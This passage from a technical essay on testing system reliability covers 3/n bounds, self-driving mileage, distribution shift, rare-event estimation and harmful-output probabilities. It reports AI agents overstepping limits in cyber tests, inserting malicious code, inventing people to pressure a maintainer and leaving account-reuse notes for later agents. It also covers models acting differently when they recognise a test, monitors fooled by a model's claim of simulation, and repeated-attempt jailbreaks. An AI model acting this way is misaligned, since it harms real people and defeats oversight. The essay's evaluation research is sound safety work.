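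An engineer can run two separately built systems side by side and raise an alarm when they disagree, but the systems may fail together too often for this to replace such long tests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and nowhere else. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs, and two versions fail together once in 10,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a million. Two networks trained on the same examples probably share many of their hard inputs too.

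Running the tests faster than real time helps more. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, but can be tested ten times a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for a flight controller. They set this case aside because real-time systems receive inputs many times a second and usually take about as long to test as to use. A neural network on its own can be much quicker to test. If an ACAS Xu network gave advice once a second, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per input. Showing that rate would take about 10¹³ tests without a failure, or four months at a million tests a second. Methods that steer tests towards rare failures can reduce the number further. But for the result to hold, D would have to describe air traffic correctly down to encounters that make up less than one input in a trillion,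 and nobody has records that good.

Industry has long faced this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

### Counting miles

In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of roughly 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

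Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered almost exactly that distance, over 270 million miles, by the end of June 2026. This isn't enough to show that it has passed RAND's test, which allows no deaths, because Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. One death would raise the distance needed to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

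Less extreme crashes are more common, so the same miles give much more evidence about them. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, a reduction of 55. These figures imply about 58 crashes for the human benchmark and about three for Waymo. With three observed, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's expected number is 7.75, so the true reduction is at least 86% if the benchmark is right.

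These figures come from Waymo itself. Quartz (2026), covering the data up to March, reports that the research has passed peer review but that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. RAND's death rate covers all American roads, including rural highways, so a fair test of Waymo's cars would need the human death rate on the streets they use.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave a cybersecurity challenge to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst of these failures, in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's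 maintainer to accept it.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. However, the runs involved seven models, and nearly all the problems came from one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
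| All seven | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

The overall figure depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as many times, the figure would probably have been higher, even though no model would have behaved differently.

Even the interval for Mythos 5 is doubtful, because it assumes the runs were independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions it recorded came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Nine connected runs give less information than nine independent ones, so the interval should be wider, but the counts alone don't show by how much.

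The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how often the public versions of these models would do such things, and AISI does not claim otherwise. But the report does refute the property "these agents never act against real people".

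### Tests that influence one another

Asking the same question repeatedly is a more common source of dependence than agents leaving each other messages. Suppose a tester takes 100 prompts, collects 100 answers to each, finds no failures, and reports a bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, on the failure rate. If the model's answers to any one prompt are nearly all good or nearly all bad, the tester has learned about only 100 prompts, and the bound for a new prompt is about 3%. Repeated answers support a claim about the prompt they came from, and Nazeri and colleagues limit their bounds to a single fixed prompt.

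When test results depend on one another, failures usually cluster on a few prompts, days or places, with none elsewhere. A cautious tester can treat each cluster as one test.

### When real inputs differ from the tests

These bounds apply only to inputs drawn from D. If 1% of the inputs in real use are of a kind that D never produces, the system could pass 3 million tests and still fail on every one of those inputs. Researchers call a difference between the inputs in testing and in use *distribution shift*. The failure probability in use can exceed the one in testing by as much as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. To support a claim that the failure probability in use is about 10⁻⁹, D must therefore match the distribution in use to within about 10⁻⁹ by this measure.

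Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. The problem is at least as bad for AI agents. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and admits that it had not anticipated them in its checks before release. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

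Two later sets of tests show how much the choice of scenarios affects the measured failure rate. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, its newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. AISI researchers built 100 simulated scenarios around a similar kind of attack, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The two groups also counted somewhat different things as failures, but no one could have predicted either figure from a confidence interval around the other.

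Sometimes a mismatch between test inputs and real inputs becomes obvious only when a system fails in use more often than its bound allows. To find the mismatch earlier, a tester can train a small classifier to distinguish logged real inputs from test inputs. If the classifier does better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, the distributions differ.

### Repairing and testing again

When a test fails, developers usually repair the system and run the tests again. If every test then passes, the 3/n bound no longer applies, because the developers have adjusted the system to those inputs. A network retrained on its own test failures might simply have memorised them, in which case it would score higher on the old tests than on newly drawn ones.

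Drawing new tests for each version solves most, but not all, of this problem. Suppose a team makes 20 versions, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that plans up to 20 attempts can compensate by limiting the chance that a bad version passes to 0.25% per attempt instead of 5%. The bound after a run with no failures is then about 6/n instead of 3/n, so the team needs only about twice as many tests to get the same bound.

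Engineers have also tried to use the history of repairs as evidence, with *reliability growth models* that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers remove faults. Butler and Finelli apply one to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. By extrapolation, the program would meet their flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

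They also point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence has to come from a long run without failures after the repair. Neural networks make this harder, because retraining can change every weight at once, so earlier tests may provide little evidence about the new version. If Waymo updated its driving software during its 270 million miles, several different systems drove those miles.

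### Who decides what counts as a failure

Judging a test of property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks means comparing five numbers, but judging a chatbot's answer requires a person or program to decide whether the text is harmful. The method of Nazeri and colleagues works with any judge, such as a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Its guarantee therefore applies to what that judge labels harmful, which may differ from what a careful person would.

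A clean run limits only the rate of failures that the judge would catch. If the judge misses a share m of all failures, the bound on the total failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/(n(1 − m)), so a judge that misses nine failures out of ten makes the bound ten times larger. Measuring m requires a collection of known failures, and a fairly safe system produces few. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 3,000 tests of even a perfect system will produce about 30 false alarms, which people will have to review.

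In its review, Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, using a model to review the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. This scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the scan. Even if they were a random sample, the scan could still miss up to 53% of such incidents, by the same formula as before, 1 − 0.05^(1/4).

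A judge can also miss the worst cases more often than the mild ones. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this false claim.

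### Inputs that an attacker chooses

A failure probability of one in a trillion is excellent if inputs come from D, but an attacker has no reason to draw inputs from D. An attacker can compute an image like the altered photograph of a sloth that a classifier labelled a race car, even though random sampling would almost never produce it.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot argue that testing gives only a lower limit on the number of failing inputs, while security needs an upper one. This is compatible with the 3/n rule, which gives an upper limit on how often inputs from D fail, but no useful limit on how many failing inputs exist or how easy they are to find. A directed search can therefore soon find failures that random tests missed. Goodfellow and Papernot add that testing with attacks has a similar weakness, because a model that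 withstands one quick method of altering images may still fail against a slower and more thorough one.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a chatbot's answers are partly random and it complies with a forbidden request once in 1,000 attempts, someone who repeats the request 3,000 times has a 95% chance of success. The same formula gives a tester's chance of seeing a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

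Unlike ordinary software, a language model may find clues in its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, and behave differently because of them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately examines how well models can distinguish a test from real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' written reasoning in their 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often the models stated that their tool results were fabricated, which they were. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the six other models in fewer than 10%. This could make a model look more dangerous than it is, since it might attack a target only because it believes the target is fake. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but that figure doesn't show what it would do to a real target.

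A model may behave unusually well if it works out that a test concerns its own conduct. Mythos 5 suggested that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 60%. Anthropic's later models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also recognised the purpose of the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better training in good conduct.

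Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognised 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation rises from 0.3% to 3%. In practice the tester doesn't know which 100 they are, because a model's written reasoning may omit things that affect its actions.

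One way to investigate is to change the clues and run the model again. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the record of the July incident, changing the model's summary of its earlier work in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone real, yet it went on attacking in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (exact 95% interval 3% to 31%). They left Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

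They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had also described the maintainer, a real person, as simulated.

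## Steering tests towards rare failures

Estimating a failure probability takes more tests than putting an upper limit on it. A run of n tests with no failures gives an upper limit of about 3/n, but estimating the actual value requires observing many failures. With k failures, the typical error of the estimate is about 1/√k of its value, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If a system fails on one input in a million, random testing needs about 100 million tests to find that many, which takes more than three years at one test per second.

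Nearly all of those tests pass, so the tester learns almost nothing from them. A tester who has some idea which inputs are likely to cause failures can concentrate on those. The toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose output always equals its input, shows how this works and how it can go wrong.

### Searching for the worst case

Falsification turns testing into an optimisation problem. The tester defines a score that rises as an input gets closer to violating the property. For the property "y is never below −9.999", the score can be −y. The search starts from a random input, computes the gradient (how much the score changes when each input number changes slightly), moves the input in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. For an image classifier, the score might be the model's output for a wrong label minus its output for the right one, and a single gradient calculation gives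 the direction in which to change every pixel.

Text is harder to search because a token can't change slightly. Search programs use the gradient to suggest token swaps, then run the model to see whether each swap helped. When the tester can't see the weights, a second program can learn by trial and error which inputs bring the system closer to failure.

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. It may have got stuck at a local optimum, and exact solvers sometimes find violations that such attacks missed. Nor does a successful search show how often the system fails. On the toy network, the search reaches x = −10 regardless of how often such inputs occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it searches over the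 wrong kind of input.

### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous inputs, but it corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the distribution D that the tester cares about. The tester draws inputs from another distribution, q, which favours failures, and counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) of a failure instead of a whole one:

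failure probability = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x) if x fails, 0 if it passes]

Suppose D draws x evenly between −10 and 10. Then y falls below −9.999 once in 20,000 inputs, and measuring that probability to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 2 million tests. Now let q draw x evenly between −10 and −9.99. This interval is 2,000 times shorter, so each x in it comes up 2,000 times as often as under D, and we count each failure as 1/2,000 of a failure. One test in ten fails, which gives the correct probability, 1/10 × 1/2,000 = 1/20,000. The same accuracy now takes about 900 tests.

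The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to p(x). Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single test would give the exact answer. But computing the weight would require already knowing that probability.

The method underestimates the failure probability when q leaves out some of the failures. Suppose y must also never be above 9.999. The true failure probability is now 1 in 10,000, but a tester who knows only about the lower end and draws only from there will still get 1 in 20,000. The tester would see no sign of the error in the results, because the estimate is stable from run to run and its error bars are narrow. Running more tests narrows the error bars further without correcting the estimate.

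A common precaution is to draw some of the tests, say a tenth, from D itself. No weight can then exceed 10, and the estimator is unbiased again, meaning that its average over very many runs is correct. But in a run of 1,000 tests, only about 100 come from D, and the chance that any of them hits the upper end is about 0.5%. So 199 runs in 200 still give half the true value. In the other, a single failure with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 100 times the true value.

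### Climbing in stages

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of fairly likely ones. It uses a score, as falsification does, and a series of rising levels between ordinary inputs and failures. The failure probability is the chance of reaching the first level, times the chance of reaching the second from the first, and so on. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write it as

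P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L₍K₋₁₎)

where s is the score, L₁, L₂ and so on are the levels, τ is the score at which the system fails, and K is the number of levels.

On the toy network, suppose that y must never fall below −9.99998, and that one input in a million breaks this rule. The levels can be −8, −9.8, −9.98, −9.998, −9.9998 and −9.99998, so that the range of y below each level is a tenth of the previous range. The tester draws 5,400 inputs, of which about 540 give a y below −8. The tester discards the rest, makes ten copies of each survivor, and moves every copy at random within the region where y is below −8, so that the copies are spread as D would spread them there. About 540 copies then give a y below −9.8, and the process repeats. After six rounds, the tester multiplies the six observed fractions together.

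With N inputs per round, each round adds about 0.9/(0.1 × N) = 9/N to the squared relative error. Six rounds add 54/N, so a relative error of 10% requires N = 5,400, or about 32,000 inputs in total. Plain sampling needs 100 million. For a failure probability of one in a trillion, twelve rounds of 10,800 inputs would be enough, about 130,000 in total, whereas plain sampling would need 100 trillion.

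These figures assume that the copies have become independent of their parents by the end of each round. In practice the copies still resemble their parents, so the method needs more draws, sometimes many more. A worse problem is that splitting works well when scores improve gradually towards a failure, but can miss a failure surrounded by safe inputs. Suppose the toy network has a flaw that makes it fail for x between 5 and 5.001. Inputs near 5 have poor scores, so the first round discards them and the remaining rounds measure only the other failures. The resulting estimate is about one in a million, although the true failure probability is now about 50 times higher. Only about one run in four would hit the flaw by luck among its first 5,400 inputs.

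### Aircraft encounters and simulated agents

Engineers used guided search on aircraft software before researchers applied it to language models. In *Adaptive stress testing of airborne collision avoidance systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their program controls everything random in a simulated encounter, such as how the other aircraft manoeuvres, and looks for a sequence of events that leads to a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

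An unrestricted search would soon make the other pilot fly in ways no pilot does. Adaptive stress testing prevents this by penalizing the search for each unlikely event. At every time step, the program's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the event it caused, which is more negative for less likely events. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole encounter, so the program gets the highest total for the most probable near collision it can find. If an encounter ends without a near collision, the program receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

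The output is a list of plausible accidents that engineers can examine one by one. This list is more useful for repairs than a list of freak events, but it doesn't give the overall probability of failure, because a thousand moderately unlikely ways to collide may together be more probable than the single most likely one.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind also wanted to estimate the probability of failure. They studied a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, both controlled by agents trained by trial and error. By the end of training, these agents failed so rarely that random tests could miss their failures entirely, in some cases even when testing used as much computing power as training. The failures were also too rare to provide data for learning where to look.

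Earlier versions of the agent from the same training run failed far more often than the finished agent, and those failures had already been recorded. The researchers used them to train a second network to predict which starting situations are dangerous. They then tested the finished agent mainly in those situations and used importance weights to estimate its failure rate under ordinary conditions. They report finding failures and estimating their rates several orders of magnitude faster than with random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days.

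The reduction in tests depends on the finished agent failing in the same sort of situation as its predecessors. This is plausible when training gradually makes one kind of mistake rarer. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of mistake, the predictor will have had no examples of it to learn from and will steer the tests elsewhere.

### Rare outputs of small language models

A language model's output depends on two sources of chance, the prompt a user happens to send and the random choice of words in the answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed the second by making the model always pick its highest-scoring token. They then asked how often a random prompt makes a particular token score highest.

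Wu and Hilton chose models small enough to find the true probabilities by brute force. They ran three transformers, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbled English words. From each set of results, they picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each estimation method recovered these probabilities using about 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually find no example of the token.

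Two of their methods use importance sampling. One draws each token of the prompt independently, but raises the probability of tokens that, according to the gradient, increase the target's score. The other takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change so that it spends more time on prompts where the target scores highly, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only when they appear together.

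The other two methods estimate how often the target gets the highest score without looking for examples. The first fits a variant of the normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap should close. The second uses activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its final scores. It splits each of 65,536 lists of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial lists to test. This works only if the two parts are independent.

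Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by t/e − ln(t/e) − 1, where t is the true probability and e the estimate. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. It is zero for a perfect estimate and grows as the ratio moves away from 1.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Fitted normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
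| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performs best, and the random walk does better on the largest model, probably because tokens interact more there. The estimates are still rough. An estimate scores 1.48 if it is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The recombination method improved with many more samples but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling, so the assumption of independence must cause part of its error.

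Importance sampling has a theoretical weakness, however, because it has to find at least one example of a failure. Wu and Hilton give the case of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. It isn't feasible to find an input that produces a chosen string, but we can estimate the string's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. If a model's failures are that hard to find, a method that analyses the model's internal numbers might still estimate their probability.

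They also suggest using such estimates to test a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The tester would choose a distribution of prompts broad enough to give some probability, however small, to every input the model could meet in use, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. The tester then wouldn't need to predict the real inputs exactly, which no one can do. But the probabilities become smaller as the distribution becomes broader, and the methods in the table already perform poorly at one in a billion.

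### How to score an estimate of zero

The scoring affected which method did best. The importance-sampling methods often find no example for the rarest tokens and return zero, which makes the score t/e − ln(t/e) − 1 infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with the formula ax^c + b, which turns a zero into a small positive number. They chose a, b and c using the true probabilities of other tokens, which, as Parulekar and Liu point out, a developer testing a real model doesn't have.

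They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduce a method that applies splitting to the activations instead of the prompt. Because activations are continuous, the program can adjust them gradually towards producing the target token, which it can't do with words.

When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates are roughly equal, splitting beats all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties with recombination on the two-layer model. When the penalties for underestimates are much heavier, recombination beats splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling, which did best in the table above, no longer leads under either scheme.

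Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release would presumably prefer the heavier penalty for underestimates. But a method that always gives an estimate of "one in a thousand" also avoids underestimates, and it is useless. Favouring caution makes sense only if the estimates still separate dangerous models from safe ones.

When splitting is done in activation space, the program calculates the probability of a list of activations from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to a sample. They attribute some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. Also, a list of activations that produces the target token may not correspond to any prompt, much like a spurious counterexample in a verifier.

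### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer may test a chatbot on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Even if the test prompts are representative, the worst prompt out of billions will be worse than the worst out of 1,000. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast how much worse.

A tester can measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when every sampled answer was harmless. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in 3,000 attempts is more worrying than one that produces it once in 9 million, although ten attempts at either will almost certainly produce only harmless answers. If the unwanted behaviour is writing a particular sentence, the tester can compute the probability in a single run by multiplying the probabilities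 that the model gives to the sentence's tokens.

The forecast comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability e into a score ψ = −ln(−ln e), which increases with e, and assume that the scores follow the pattern named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. Far enough into the tail, this gives a straight line:

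ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n.

For the original probability e, −ln e shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose tests show that it is 16 for the worst prompt in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000.

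| Number of prompts | −ln e for the worst one | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |

A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts might see no harmful answers, yet could expect at least one of the next 100,000 prompts to produce a harmful answer about one in every seven times it is run.

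To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts meant to elicit instructions, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, they forecast how likely the worst prompt in a group of up to 90,000 was to elicit a fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact. They tested two Claude models and the versions of them from before safety training. The forecast probabilities were off by a factor of about 50 on average (a mean error of 1.7 in the base-10 logarithm), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

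They also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The errors lean towards overestimates, which are safer. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. When no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but some later prompt did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. They had similar success forecasting how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). However, multiple-choice answers may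 be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts.

The total risk can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to elicit a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, at least one harmful answer is nearly certain.

The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data, and ten points can't show whether it does. In the example above, suppose that one prompt in 20,000 uses a different trick that works half the time. Among 100,000 prompts there would be about five of these, so the worst elicitation probability would be at least 50%, not 13.5%. A test set of 1,000 prompts would have only a 5% chance of including any. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them over billions of prompts would be too expensive. They also assume that users will keep sending the same kinds of prompt,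 which people trying to break a model will not do.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

The remaining source of chance is the sampling of the model's words. To study it, a tester keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model produces a certain kind of answer.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrowed a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. They applied it to TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, and asked how often the model continues the opening of a story about a rhinoceros with text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences.

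The program starts with a complete story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then uses a random rule that favours difficult text to choose between the old version and the new one. By repeating these steps many thousands of times, the program draws stories from the model's distribution multiplied by a factor that grows with difficulty. The researchers ran the process with biases of several strengths, towards both difficult and easy text, and combined the results using weights that undo the bias.

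With about 400 million generated tokens, the researchers could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could reach with the same number. The smallest estimates are the least certain. When the researchers doubled the length of the runs, some estimates in the tails changed by almost 100%, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

The method also produces examples. Surprisingly, the stories with the highest difficulty were not sophisticated. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend called Trurururu, and the syllable "ru" repeats until the word is extremely long. The model gives such text a fairly high probability because, after enough repetitions, another "ru" is the obvious next token. Without these examples, a tester might have concluded from the estimate that the model sometimes writes for university students.

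Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method related to splitting that never changes the model's distribution. Suppose the model has begun 1,000 stories, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and 10 of them seem to be turning toxic. Plain sampling would finish all 1,000. Weighted ensemble sampling might instead continue 500 copies of the 10 suspicious beginnings and 500 of the other 990. The suspicious group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each of its copies now has a weight of 0.00002. If five of these copies end as toxic stories, they add 0.0001 to the estimate. The program repeats this regrouping every few tokens.

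Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the stories. The grouping does strongly affect how much the estimate varies. They tested the method on another TinyStories model with a prompt that leads to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Grouping stories by how toxic they already were did worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story show little about whether it will become toxic. Grouping by the model's internal activations early on and by toxicity later worked best, and was about as good as plain sampling with twice as many stories.

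That gain is modest, and the evidence for the method's accuracy is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues report that their best versions came within 1% to 4% of the true probability, while two rival methods missed by 10% and 35%. But the value they treat as true is itself an estimate from about a million ordinary stories, of which only 13 were toxic. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 21 in a million, which includes the estimates from all of these methods.

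A more convincing experiment by Liu and colleagues shows what happens when a proposal misses some of the failures. The two rival methods bias the model towards toxic stories and correct for this with weights. One, by Angell and colleagues, draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Liu and colleagues set up all the methods for a strict definition of "toxic" and then, without generating new stories, widened the definition to include milder cases. The true probability, this time based on about 300 toxic stories, rose to 289 in a million. The rival methods gave estimates of 113 and 121, roughly 60% too low. Weighted ensemble sampling gave between 285 and 330, depending on the grouping.

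The rival methods had done well under the original definition, but a user who changed the definition would have seen no warning in their output. A user could realistically make the mistake of reusing old samples, because doing so is tempting and organisations do revise their rules about what counts as harmful.

Liu and colleagues also tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with safety training, using prompts that request harmful material. Its estimates were closer to the reference values than those of rival methods in all three categories they report. However, the answers they tested for had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to measure with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of answers.

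### Lower bounds that are certain

All the probabilities so far are estimates, and their error bars are valid only if the search reached every important kind of failure. Nazeri and colleagues show that one can also get a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, not just one that is 95% certain.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the exact probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers in any part of that tree gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues count every answer with a harmful beginning as harmful, so when their program reaches such a beginning, it can add the probability of the whole branch without searching the rest of it.

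To find harmful branches quickly, the program compares the model's activations with a direction that separates harmful from harmless answers in a set of examples, and explores the most suspicious and most probable branches first. If that direction is misleading, the program finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is lower but still true. In importance sampling, a poor choice of which cases to sample can make the estimate wrong.

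With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the researchers used slightly different wording to ask Microsoft's Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. They counted an answer as harmful if it named certain chemicals. Plain sampling with the same budget produced no harmful answer from either model.

| Model (at temperature 1) | Certain lower bound | Upper bound from sampling, 95% confidence |
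|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

The lower bounds prove that both models can give an answer that the judge counts as harmful, and the program has found the text of such answers. The lower bounds give little information about how often this happens. For Llama, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower one. The upper bounds are loose because 1,000 tokens amount to only about 12 complete answers from Phi-4 and 69 from Llama.

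A bigger budget would raise the lower bounds, but lowering the upper bounds takes a different kind of evidence. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of complete harmless answers and subtract the total from 1 to get an upper bound. Unless the answers are short, though, the probability is spread over so many wordings that the total would usually stay tiny, and the bound would stay close to 1.

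Steering doesn't justify a lower upper bound on the failure rate unless one assumes something about where the failures are. A system that scrambled its input like SHA-256, for example, might fail on one in a million inputs, scattered at random over a huge number of equally likely ones. Each new test would then have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, however the tester chose it. No search could do better than plain sampling on such a system, and n tests without a failure would justify an upper bound of 3/n and nothing lower. Real networks are surely more orderly, which is why steering finds failures so much faster. But a tester who claims a much lower bound after n steered tests is relying on that order, and running the network on more inputs can't prove that it exists.

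## Proving a property of a neural network

A proof starts from the arithmetic inside a network instead of a sample of its outputs, so it can cover every input in a region, including inputs that no search would reach. A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Its output is their sum:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

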